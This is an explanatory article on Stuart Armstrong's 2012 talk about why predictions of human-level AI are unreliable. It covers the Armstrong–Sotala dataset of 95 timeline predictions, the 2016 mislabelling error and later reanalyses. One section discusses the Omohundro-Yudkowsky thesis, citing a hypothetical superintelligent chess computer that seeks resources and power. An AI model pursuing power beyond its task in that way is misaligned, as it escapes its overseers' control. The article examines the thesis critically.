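# Stuart Armstrong's 2012 Singularity Summit talk on the unreliability of AI predictions

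## The talk and the predictions behind it

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the talk *How We're Predicting AI* in October 2012 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. He argued that predictions of when human-level AI will arrive deserve little trust. Human-level AI, which Armstrong calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a machine that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. Since the 1950s, researchers, philosophers and journalists had been predicting when it would arrive. Part of Armstrong's case was theoretical, that forecasting AI is the sort of task experts tend to do badly. The rest came from 95 published predictions he had analysed with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, which ran the conference.

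Armstrong drew three conclusions. He said that experts and non-experts seem to make the same guesses, that predictions cluster, with about a third of them placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that anyone who forecasts AI should allow for much more uncertainty in both directions. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a labelling error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The other two conclusions do not depend on that comparison, so the error is not evidence for or against them.

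### The Summit and the order of publication

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded the Summit in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The programme on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists Armstrong alongside Kurzweil, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Robin Hanson. The 2012 meeting, held on 13 and 14 October at the Masonic Center, drew more than 600 people, according to MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Two months later the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to give up its own name so that people would not confuse the two. It announced its new name on 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013), and later writers often use that name for the 2012 work.

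Armstrong was a James Martin research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. The moderator said he had a background in mathematics and computational biochemistry and now worked on decision theory and on the risks and possibilities of AI. Armstrong opened by thanking his co-author, Sotala, who was not there, and the Singularity Institute for inviting him.

Besides hosting the talk, the institute employed Sotala and had commissioned and paid for the data. Its stated mission was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, so it had an interest in when such intelligence might appear. The study did not give a date, and the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) concluded that nobody can say with confidence either that AI is near or that it is far off.

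Armstrong published work on the same data both before and after the talk. *AI timeline predictions* (2012), posted on 17 August on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and AI, gave the first results. Five days later, Armstrong released the spreadsheet and his rules for reading it in *AI timeline prediction data*. The audience in San Francisco could therefore check the numbers, and his closing slide listed where to find the files. He also wrote a short summary of the talk, *Singularity Summit*, for the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog at Oxford. In it he wrote that "your gut feeling is as good as any expert's", meaning that neither is any good, and warned readers against falling back on their own hunches.

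The full paper, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), followed the talk and sets out the method at length. It appeared in the proceedings of Beyond AI, a conference held in Pilsen, in the Czech Republic, on 5 and 6 November. Springer reprinted it in a collection of chapters from the conference, Romportl, Zackova and Kelemen's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The e-book came out in August 2014, but the book's copyright date is 2015, so a citation of the reprint may give either year.

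### How the 2012 collection came about

Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, commissioned the collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for statements made from the 1950s to the present about the future of AI, and Sotala analysed and categorised what they found. The final collection had 257 statements.

The total is that high because the team defined predictions broadly. Armstrong and Sotala count anything that constrains what one expects of the future, whether or not it comes with a date. This includes arguments, such as that computers cannot think because they have no bodies; conditional claims, such as Hanson's that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment; and plans, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.

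Only 95 of the 257 statements are timeline predictions, which give a date or range of dates for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong wrote that these "could be construed" as timelines, and stressed the word "construed" because very few people had given a year with a probability. Some gave ranges, while others reported surveys or predicted something a little different, such as a child-like AI or a superintelligent one.

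Sotala's categories also covered how each predictor had reached the prediction. A predictor might reason from a causal model, extend a trend such as Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip), or offer a philosophical argument. The category "expert authority" covers predictions that rest on an expert's judgement, so it excludes a leading AI researcher's prediction if it is argued from a model of computing power. The paper also divides the 95 timelines by who made them, a division that later proved faulty. It attributes 62 to people with expertise in a relevant field, such as AI research or software development, and 33 to journalists, writers and amateurs.

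Nobody can say how complete the collection is. Armstrong called the list "necessarily incomplete" in his August post. A reader asked in the comments how the team had searched, but the paper says only that Wang and Potter searched systematically, without giving search terms or listing the places they looked. The collection also consists mostly of statements people chose to make in public. Someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in three centuries, so short timelines may well be overrepresented.

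Leaving out undated statements also accounts for part of the apparent growth in very long forecasts. Armstrong noted that in the early days of computing, people were quite willing to declare AI impossible. Those claims are not among the 95 predictions because they had no date. Pessimists in later decades were more inclined to say "in a century or two", and those statements are included.

### From a statement to a single year

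To compare the timelines, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, his "median estimate". A prediction's horizon is the number of years from when it was made to that date. For example, a 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 1990 has a horizon of 20 years. Most of the talk's statistical claims are about horizons, so they depend on how Armstrong chose the year.

He did this part alone, and he published his rules with the data. The table applies them to some invented statements.

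| Statement | Rule | Median estimate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2010: "between 2030 and 2050" | Midpoint of the range, rounded down | 2040 | 30 years |
| In 2005: "10% by 2020, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2100" | The year with a 50% likelihood | 2045 | 40 years |
| In 2009: five experts answer 2020, 2030, 2045, 2080 and 2150 | The prediction of the median expert | 2045 | 36 years |
| In 2000: "superintelligent machines by 2060" | The stated date, uncorrected | 2060 | 60 years |

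Some predictions needed no conversion. Armstrong and Sotala cite Kurzweil's written prediction that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. For the rest, Armstrong entered only the date the predictor had given or the midpoint of the predictor's range. He never adjusted a date to fit what he thought the person must have meant.

That restriction explains the last row of the table. Someone who predicts superintelligent machines by 2060 presumably expects human-level ones earlier, so 2060 is too late as an estimate for human-level AI. A date predicted for partial AI is too early. Armstrong left both kinds unadjusted because the list contained few of either, in roughly equal numbers. This is a reasonable defence of the average if the two errors are of similar size. It is a weaker defence of a claim about how many predictions fall within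 a particular ten-year band, because either error can put a prediction in the wrong band.

One of the 95 entries is Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He kept it in the analysis, classed it as a non-expert prediction, and said he no longer stood by the date. The paper also cites a manuscript he wrote in 2007 as an example of a forecast based only on the predictor's feelings.

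In August, Armstrong called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary". In the talk, he described the process as "somewhat subjective" and encouraged the audience to try it themselves. He had posted a second copy of the spreadsheet without his estimates for this purpose, and he asked anyone who used it to decide on their criteria before they started.

### What a single year conceals

The rules discard each predictor's own uncertainty. Forecasts of "between 2035 and 2045" and "between 2000 and 2080" both become 2040, although the second is far less precise. This loss matters because the talk's main advice was to widen the error bars, and the 95 median estimates do not show how wide the predictors' own error bars were. The scatter in the data reflects disagreement between predictors, so it cannot be used to distinguish those who were overconfident from those who were suitably unsure.

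Surveys lose even more, because a poll of many experts becomes one point with the same weight as a remark by a single journalist. A reader of the August post asked why the team had not entered the individual answers where the surveys reported them.

The wording of some predictions is ambiguous. If someone wrote in 1990 that AI would arrive "within thirty years", the phrase could mean an end date, which gives a median estimate of 2020 and a horizon of 30 years, or a range that begins at once, which gives 2005 and 15 years. Armstrong knew of the problem and settled such cases by reading extracts from the original texts. The choice of reading affects his results. "Within forty years", for example, gives a horizon of either 40 or 20 years, and only the second falls in the band of 15 to 25 years that, according to the talk, contains a third of all predictions.

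AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later reviewed the data and made the same point with a longer period on its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* page. Someone who says "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's method can place their predictions 50 years apart. AI Impacts also removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that did not seem to concern general AI. It added some predictions that the original search had missed, and ended up with 65 instead of 95.

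AI Impacts then interpreted the statements by its own rule. For each one, it recorded the first year by which the speaker implied AI was more likely than not, the last year by which the speaker implied it was less likely than not, or both. A prediction of AI "in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second. The medians were 2037 and 2033, respectively. Under Armstrong's rules, the median was 2030 both before and after the cleaning. The median therefore moves by only a few years under a different interpretation, which is reassuring about the general picture. The cluster at 15 to 25 years is less certain, because a shift of that size can move a prediction into or out of that range.

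The predictors were not all talking about the same kind of machine, which is the hardest problem to fix. Armstrong and Sotala define AI as a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance", but they could not impose that definition on people who had written decades earlier. Alan Turing's forecast for 2000 was about how often a machine would pass his test. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had written of an "Omega point" around 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala concede that it takes close reading to work out what would count as an Omega point.

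In the question period, an audience member asked whether Armstrong had tried to filter the predictions by what each person meant by AGI. He pointed out that Google's search engine and Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, were arguably already superhuman in certain respects. Armstrong said he had kept any prediction of "something in the vicinity of an AGI", mainly because there was so little data that breaking it into categories would let him say even less. He had 95 predictions spread over six decades, so splitting them among five definitions would have left an average of 19 each. Because he kept them together, some of the disagreement in the data may be about what counts as AI rather than when anything will happen. When the questioner asked whether people even know what they are predicting, Armstrong laughed and said that this was one more reason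 to increase the uncertainty.

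## Why Armstrong expected forecasts of AI to be poor

Before showing any data, Armstrong argued that we should expect forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. He started with a cartoon that ranks academic fields by purity, and said the same order ranks them by how well they predict. Physicists predict better than sociologists, mainly because they have better methods. Some fields can deduce their results, others can run experiments, and historians can at least study past examples. Nobody had built a human-level AI in 2012, so forecasters could do none of this. They relied on expert opinion, which Armstrong considered much less reliable.

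In the paper, Armstrong and Sotala rank any prediction about AI below any prediction in social science, then concede that this is "somewhat over-harsh". Moore's law has plenty of data behind it, and some forecasters, including Kurzweil, make shorter-term predictions that others can check.

A forecaster could also look at how long other ambitious technologies took, but would have to decide which ones resemble AI closely enough, and that decision is itself a matter of opinion. One audience member asked whether Armstrong had compared AI with similar problems that people had since solved. He said he would like to, but had no convenient database of predictions in other fields. Another audience member suggested spaceflight, where the forecasts of the late 1950s and early 1960s had been even more spectacularly right and wrong.

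### What makes experts good or bad

Expert opinion is reliable in some fields. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that the main finding of research on expert judgement is that its quality depends mostly on the nature of the task. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau published a list of the properties of tasks that experts do well or badly. The table applies his list to predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The paper does not discuss every property on the list, so some entries in the last column are inferences from what it says about the task.

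| Experts do well when | Experts do badly when | AI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge changes | It changes as the field does |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Unclear |
| Experts agree about what they are judging | Experts disagree | They disagree |
| The problem is more predictable | The problem is less predictable | Less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |
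| The task repeats | The task is unique | Unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable | Almost none |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible | Mostly subjective |
| The problem splits into parts | The problem does not split | It splits in part, but few forecasters try |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare | Rare |

The tolerance of errors is the only row that Armstrong and Sotala count as clearly favourable.

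Feedback matters most. A weather forecaster who predicts rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts has a good idea of how far to trust a hunch. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years must wait 20 years to check that one forecast. Shorter-term predictions can help, but only if the forecaster takes the results seriously. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on the predictions for 2009 in a book Kurzweil published in 1999. They divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could. Of the 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", which they called impressive for such specific predictions. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned put his score at 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. He had more feedback than most AI forecasters get, but he seems to have misread it.

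Armstrong illustrated expert disagreement with economists. One slide quoted Paul Krugman blaming a "Dark Age of macroeconomics" for the comments of economists in Chicago, and the next quoted a Chicago economist replying that Krugman no longer read real economics. At least one of them had to be badly overconfident, and an outsider cannot use the insights of both while they contradict each other. In the paper, Armstrong and Sotala go further, arguing that if people with the same skills and experience reach opposite views, those views do not come from the skills and experience and should be discounted. This goes too far, because disagreement limits how accurate experts can be as a group but does not show that their training is useless. Two doctors can disagree about a diagnosis and both still do better than someone with no medical training.

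Forecasters have the most control over decomposition, splitting a problem into parts and estimating each one. Armstrong told the audience that surprisingly few did this. He said far too many argued along the lines of "I feel it would be wrong to suppose" that AGI will take more than 30 years. Those who did split the problem often left out a part. A forecaster who correctly predicted when machines would recognise speech, translate and plan routes would still have to show that such modules would together form a general intelligence.

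### Grind and insight

Armstrong explained the missing part by saying that forecasters solve an easier problem than the one they face. He said people at the Future of Humanity Institute distinguished between predicting grind and predicting insight. Grind is progress that comes once enough people have worked for long enough. For example, a studio making the next Michael Bay blockbuster needs a producer, actors and marketers, and it can estimate the release date, including delays, from earlier films. Insight is progress that requires a new idea. Armstrong's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and he asked whether anyone could guess when someone would solve it. Bernhard Riemann published the conjecture in 1859, though the paper misdates it to 1885.

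Armstrong thought many AI forecasts treat a problem that needs insight as if it needed only grind. The most typical example is "Moore's law, hence AGI". The forecaster picks some property of the human brain, such as its number of synapses, and works out when computers will match it. That date may well be sound, because Moore's law is a matter of grind. But the forecaster then assumes that AGI will follow, without explaining how anyone will get it from such a computer.

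Armstrong and Sotala say that a grind forecast deserves trust only if the forecaster has made a good case that grind is enough, and that most forecasters skip this step. They do not claim that AI must need new insights. Armstrong and colleagues add that the distinction between grind and insight is one of degree, and that a Moore's law forecast still depends on an expert's judgement of how much computing power is enough, because the law does not specify that amount.

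### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong's example, the Riemann Hypothesis, has since been proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after several checking programs, some of them independent of Lean's developers, had accepted it.

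Forecasters had expected a much longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2035 just before the announcement, and the 2040s as recently as July. He notes that many users are slow to update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and got a result on a related question instead. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not expect the techniques behind that result to lead to a proof. Anthropic may have been right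 about the techniques, but readers could not have told from this that a proof was three months away.

These misses support the claim that insight is hard to date. So does the paper's other example of insight, the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who saw the betting odds on a resolution before 2028 rise from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low. Such a large rise after one piece of indirect news suggests that forecasters have little other evidence to use.

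The proof is harder to reconcile with the other half of the distinction, that hard work alone does not produce insight. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta Magazine* account of months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance. It contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt. If a company can get new mathematical ideas by running a model for long enough, insight starts to depend on effort and money, as grind does. The timing of insights could then become easier to predict, though the Metaculus forecasts suggest that this had not happened by November 2026.

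Computers can check the proof, but mathematicians are also still working out its ideas. Rubinstein's (2026) readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, runs to 265 pages and still reduces the result to thirteen statements it does not fully prove.

None of this settles whether human-level AI needs a new insight. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out in 2012 that building it differs from proving the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians knew exactly what the hypothesis said and lacked only the proof, whereas nobody could say which insights AI was missing. A computer can also check a proposed proof, but there is no comparable check for a proposed route to general intelligence.

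### Computing power since 2012

Forecasters who argued "Moore's law, hence AGI" can reply that growth in computing power has driven much of AI's progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also describe scaling laws, under which a model's performance improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. To that extent, progress in AI has resembled grind.

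Moore's law would not have predicted growth on this scale. Its usual form, a doubling every two years, multiplies computing power by 32 in a decade, while fourfold growth each year multiplies it by about a million. Much of the difference comes from money, because developers bought far more chips as well as better ones. An audience member argued in 2012 that economic factors mattered more than technological ones. Armstrong replied that there was a very strong case that AGI was held back by a lack of insights rather than a lack of economic desire to build it. The major technology firms now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues, so the audience member looks at least partly right.

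Armstrong's criticism of the reasoning still holds. Sarma and colleagues say that present-day forecasts based on computing power rest on an undemonstrated assumption that matching the brain's computing power yields AGI. Estimates of the brain's power vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the predicted date by decades. Better algorithms may also matter more than better hardware, and they are hard to forecast. Experts still disagree about whether AGI requires grind or insight. Some expect larger versions of current systems to be enough, while others, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think the field needs new ideas. The forecasters Armstrong criticised were right that computing power would matter a great deal, but most gave no reason to think it would be sufficient.

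### Whole brain emulation

Armstrong rated forecasts of whole brain emulation, the plan to simulate a scanned brain on a computer, as the best timeline predictions available. Forecasters can estimate the progress of each step, such as scanning or modelling, separately. They state their assumptions clearly, allow for several routes to the same goal and get some feedback along the way. They also argue explicitly that the task takes steady work rather than new insight, since a good enough copy of a brain should work even if nobody has a theory of intelligence. Nobody had emulated a human brain by late 2026, and today's leading AI systems were instead built by training on large amounts of data.

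Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg had run Monte Carlo simulations of when emulation might arrive. These repeat a calculation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. Sandberg simulated three scenarios, and the possible dates covered the whole century. Armstrong concluded that if the best timeline prediction is uncertain by about a hundred years, most others should be at least as uncertain.

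The simulations give good reason to distrust anyone who offers a narrow range based on a weaker method. They are less useful for estimating when human-level AI will arrive, because emulation is only one route to it and the first route to succeed will set the date. If some other method worked by 2040, the slow scenarios for emulation would not matter, so the simulations cannot show how long the wait for AI might be.

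### Trimming bold claims

Armstrong thought philosophers could say something useful about what AGIs will be like, if not about when they will come. But he said that philosophers, being experts, are massively overconfident, so their claims need more caveats. His main example was Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that computers could not cope with ambiguity. (The transcript misprints the year as 1956 at one point.) Armstrong added the caveat "using 1965 AI approaches", which makes the claim reasonable and true.

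He applied the same treatment to what he called the "Omohundro-Yudkowsky thesis", after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The strong form of the thesis is that highly intelligent AGIs will generally behave dangerously. Armstrong and colleagues give one of Omohundro's examples, a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well and which therefore seeks more resources and power. They find that the strong form needs extra assumptions. Many humans do not pursue power or self-improvement, for instance, and it is unclear why every AI would. In the talk, Armstrong narrowed the thesis to the claim that many AGI designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways. He also demanded that programmers convince moderate sceptics that their design is safe, and asked why they were going ahead if they could not.

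Trimming the claim weakens it, so it rules out less. Few people would deny that many designs "have the potential" for danger, and the claim doesn't indicate how likely the danger is. Most of its practical force comes from the demand on programmers, which is a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof. The demand has the advantage of not depending on any forecast of when AGI will arrive.

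### Wider in both directions

Armstrong defended wider error bars by arguing that someone who says AGI will arrive in 2040 is claiming that all the experts who gave other dates are wrong, and would need extraordinary evidence for that. A wider range contradicts fewer experts. When a listener asked whether this meant expecting AGI later than most people did, Armstrong said that the uncertainty should grow in both directions, because a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. His own 80% estimate, which he had not fully formalised, was 5 to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112. In 2007 he had given the date 2207, which is well outside that range.

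A reader of his August post had already objected to this kind of argument. The reader wrote that people who stop trusting experts usually end up trusting whatever guess their own brain produces, and that they should instead broaden the range in every direction. Armstrong, who also warned against hunches, largely agreed, but in the talk he did not explain how to choose the range. He offered no calculation for his limits of 5 and 100 years, so his estimate is still one expert's opinion, though a much less confident one than most.

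Armstrong gave so much weight to other people's forecasts because, he said, our opponents' opinions are "just as likely to be correct as our own" unless some objective criterion can identify the real experts. This reasoning also calls for caution, but history supports him on how hard it is to identify them. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the leading computer scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider to the field. They expected significant advances in a single summer, and Dreyfus turned out to be closer to the truth.

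However, being unable to tell who is right does not make everyone equally likely to be right. Suppose one expert says AI will arrive by 2040, another says by 2080 and a third says never. If each is equally likely to be right, "never" has a one in three chance. Adding a fourth expert who says 2060 lowers that chance to one in four, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A person may also have evidence for one side that is too weak to settle the argument but strong enough to shift the odds.

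Armstrong's advice holds even for someone who finds the early forecasts more convincing. If that person gave only a 15% chance that AI is more than a century away, their 80% range, leaving out 10% at each end, would still have to extend beyond a century.

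## What the 95 predictions showed, and the error found in 2016

If experts are bad at forecasting AI, their published predictions should contradict one another and be no better than amateurs' predictions. Armstrong looked for both signs in the 95 timeline predictions.

Some median estimates had already passed by 2012, while seven were later than 2100. Armstrong and Sotala report that gaps of 50 years between predictions are common, even among experts. Most of the dates must therefore be wrong, no matter when human-level AI arrives.

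To compare experts with amateurs, they counted how many predictions in each group had a horizon of 16 to 25 years, the most common range.

| Label in the 2012 paper | Predictions | Horizon of 16–25 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| "Non-expert" | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

They called the experts' figure weak evidence that experts prefer this range. They were more disturbed that the two groups' graphs looked almost identical, which hinted that both groups arrive at their dates through similar psychological processes. They added that experts might still be more accurate. A third graph, of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, resembled the other two, so they inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same biases as the failed ones.

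### The Maes–Garreau law

One popular explanation for bad forecasts is wishful thinking. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named the law in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who expected people to copy their minds onto computers tended to predict it would happen around their own seventieth birthdays.

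Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and they concluded that the law does not hold. An earlier version of the test, in August, had found 6 of 37.

The 22% figure is hard to interpret alone because some predictions would fall in that window by chance, and the paper does not estimate how many. AI Impacts instead tested whether horizons shrink steadily with age, as the law implies. The correlation between age and horizon was −0.017, which is practically zero. A few extremely long horizons could hide a modest effect, but neither test supports the law.

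### The mislabelled column

On 17 May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a correction to the comparison of experts with non-experts. Armstrong's public spreadsheet has no column for whether a predictor is an expert, but one of its eight columns for how the predictor arrived at the date is labelled "expert authority". Grace concluded that Armstrong and Sotala had misread this label as a description of the person.

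The numbers fit her explanation exactly. Sixty-two predictions carry the label and 33 do not, the same split as between the paper's "experts" and "non-experts". Five people were also counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another: Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec. Sotala suggested that a column must have been misread, and both authors agreed that the finding rested on an error.

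These repeated names make up only a little over 10% of the data, so they cannot explain all of the similarity. Grace also found that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were wrongly listed as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, reports that Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and that the article gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

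The paper had in effect compared two mixed groups. One combined experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who relied on experts. The other combined experts who gave reasons with most of the remaining non-experts. Grace considered this division close to random, since the same person might explain a date on one occasion and simply state it on another. Two such groups would be unlikely to look very different.

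AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, last updated in June 2015, already described the finding as in doubt because of errors in the analysis. Grace explained that she had delayed the correction because she hoped to classify everyone properly and repeat the comparison. She eventually published it without doing so, to stop people relying on the result.

### Armstrong's new table

Armstrong contributed a replacement analysis to Grace's post. It used AI Impacts' four groups of predictors: AGI researchers, who work specifically on general intelligence; other AI researchers; futurists; and everyone else. The counts in the last column are inferred. They are the whole numbers that reproduce Armstrong's percentages, and they roughly match the group sizes that AI Impacts gives.

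| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Implied counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This window covers 15 years instead of the original ten, yet it contains 36% of the predictions overall, the same share the paper had reported for the narrower window. The predictions therefore look less tightly bunched than they did in 2012, although the two figures come from different versions of the data and different ways of reading each statement.

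The groups also seem to disagree. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The median was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, but those two groups had only six predictions each. Whether experts are more optimistic than non-experts therefore depends on which experts and which non-experts one compares.

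### Too few predictions to show sameness

Correct labels would not have rescued the original claim, because 95 predictions are too few to show that two groups are alike. The shares in the 16–25 year range were 39.4% for "non-experts" and 33.9% for "experts", a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance from sample to sample, is

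√(0.339 × 0.661 / 62 + 0.394 × 0.606 / 33) ≈ 0.104,

or about 10.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −15 to +26 points. The data are compatible with non-experts choosing this range much more often than experts, and also with their choosing it much less often. To narrow the interval to five points either way, Armstrong would have needed roughly 700 predictions in each group.

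Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the entries as independent. Several came from the same people, and others probably came from people who had read one another's work.

The small differences between the two graphs were within the range of chance, which weakens Armstrong's case. When chance alone can produce large differences, failing to see any is little evidence that the groups really agree. A reader of the August post had noticed that the differences were within this range, but thought that this strengthened the case. The same caution applies to the new table. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is 27 points, but its interval runs from about −6 to +59, so the table does not prove that they differ either.

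Even if a larger sample had shown that experts and non-experts give the same dates, Armstrong would still have needed to explain why. AI Impacts points out that amateurs may be repeating what experts tell them, in which case the match would not be evidence that the experts lack knowledge.

### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

The clustering claim does not depend on the labels, but its range of 15 to 25 years came from the same data used to test it. In August, Armstrong tested the stereotype that people always predict new technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The histogram did not quite fit, and he remarked that 15 to 25 years would have fit better. By the time of the paper, "15 to 25 years" had become the folk theory that Armstrong and Sotala were testing. A range chosen because it contains the peak will always look like a cluster, so the same data cannot confirm it.

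The peak is unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong counted 12 predictions more than 75 years ahead, which leaves 83. If these were spread evenly over 75 years, about 11 would fall in any ten-year range, whereas 34 fall in the range of 16 to 25 years. But nobody should expect an even spread, because people who think a technology is possible, and who bother to write about it, will tend to give dates in the next few decades whether or not they are biased.

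The more serious charge against the predictions is that they put AI about 20 years away however much time passes. I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, made three such predictions. Muehlhauser quotes his 1959 guess that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 Good expected intelligent machines to drive an explosive development in science in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994. The predicted dates were about 20, 16 and 24 years away.

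Across the whole collection, AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between a prediction's date and its horizon. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar horizons. A moving horizon would produce this pattern, but most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so their horizons had little time to change. Muehlhauser counts only three published individual predictions between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

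All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But these six may not represent their field, because the best-known early forecasters seem to have been more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also describes, 42% expected adult human-level machines to take more than 50 years.

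A moving horizon can also arise without bias. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. Their median estimate is about 23 years away today, and it will still be about 23 years away in ten years if AI has not arrived by then. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out more generally that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look the same after time has passed. But someone with such a belief should give a wide range of dates, and many of the forecasters in the collection gave a single date.

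### Why the failed predictions mislead

The resemblance between failed predictions and the whole collection seemed to be Armstrong's best evidence that forecasters had not improved. AI Impacts argues that the inference is wrong, because short predictions fail first. A simple case shows the problem. Imagine that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed:

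| Made in | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |

Half of the failed predictions have a horizon of 10 years, compared with a third of all the predictions. People's forecasting habits never changed, yet the failed predictions have shorter horizons than the rest. For the failures to match the full collection, later predictions would have needed shorter horizons than earlier ones.

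So the match that Armstrong and Sotala found suggests, if anything, that forecasting habits had changed, though 15 failures are weak evidence of that too. The direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 is a better guide, and it gives some reason to worry that newer forecasts rely on methods no better than the old ones.

### Who made the predictions

A cluster in published predictions may also reflect who publishes them. AI Impacts compared the collection with seven surveys of similar groups, whose members were asked for a prediction instead of volunteering one. In about half of the surveys, the predicted dates were later than in the public statements, and in the rest they were roughly the same. AI Impacts estimated the overall difference at around a decade but warned that the comparison was rough. A difference of that size is enough to move a typical prediction out of the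 15–25 year range.

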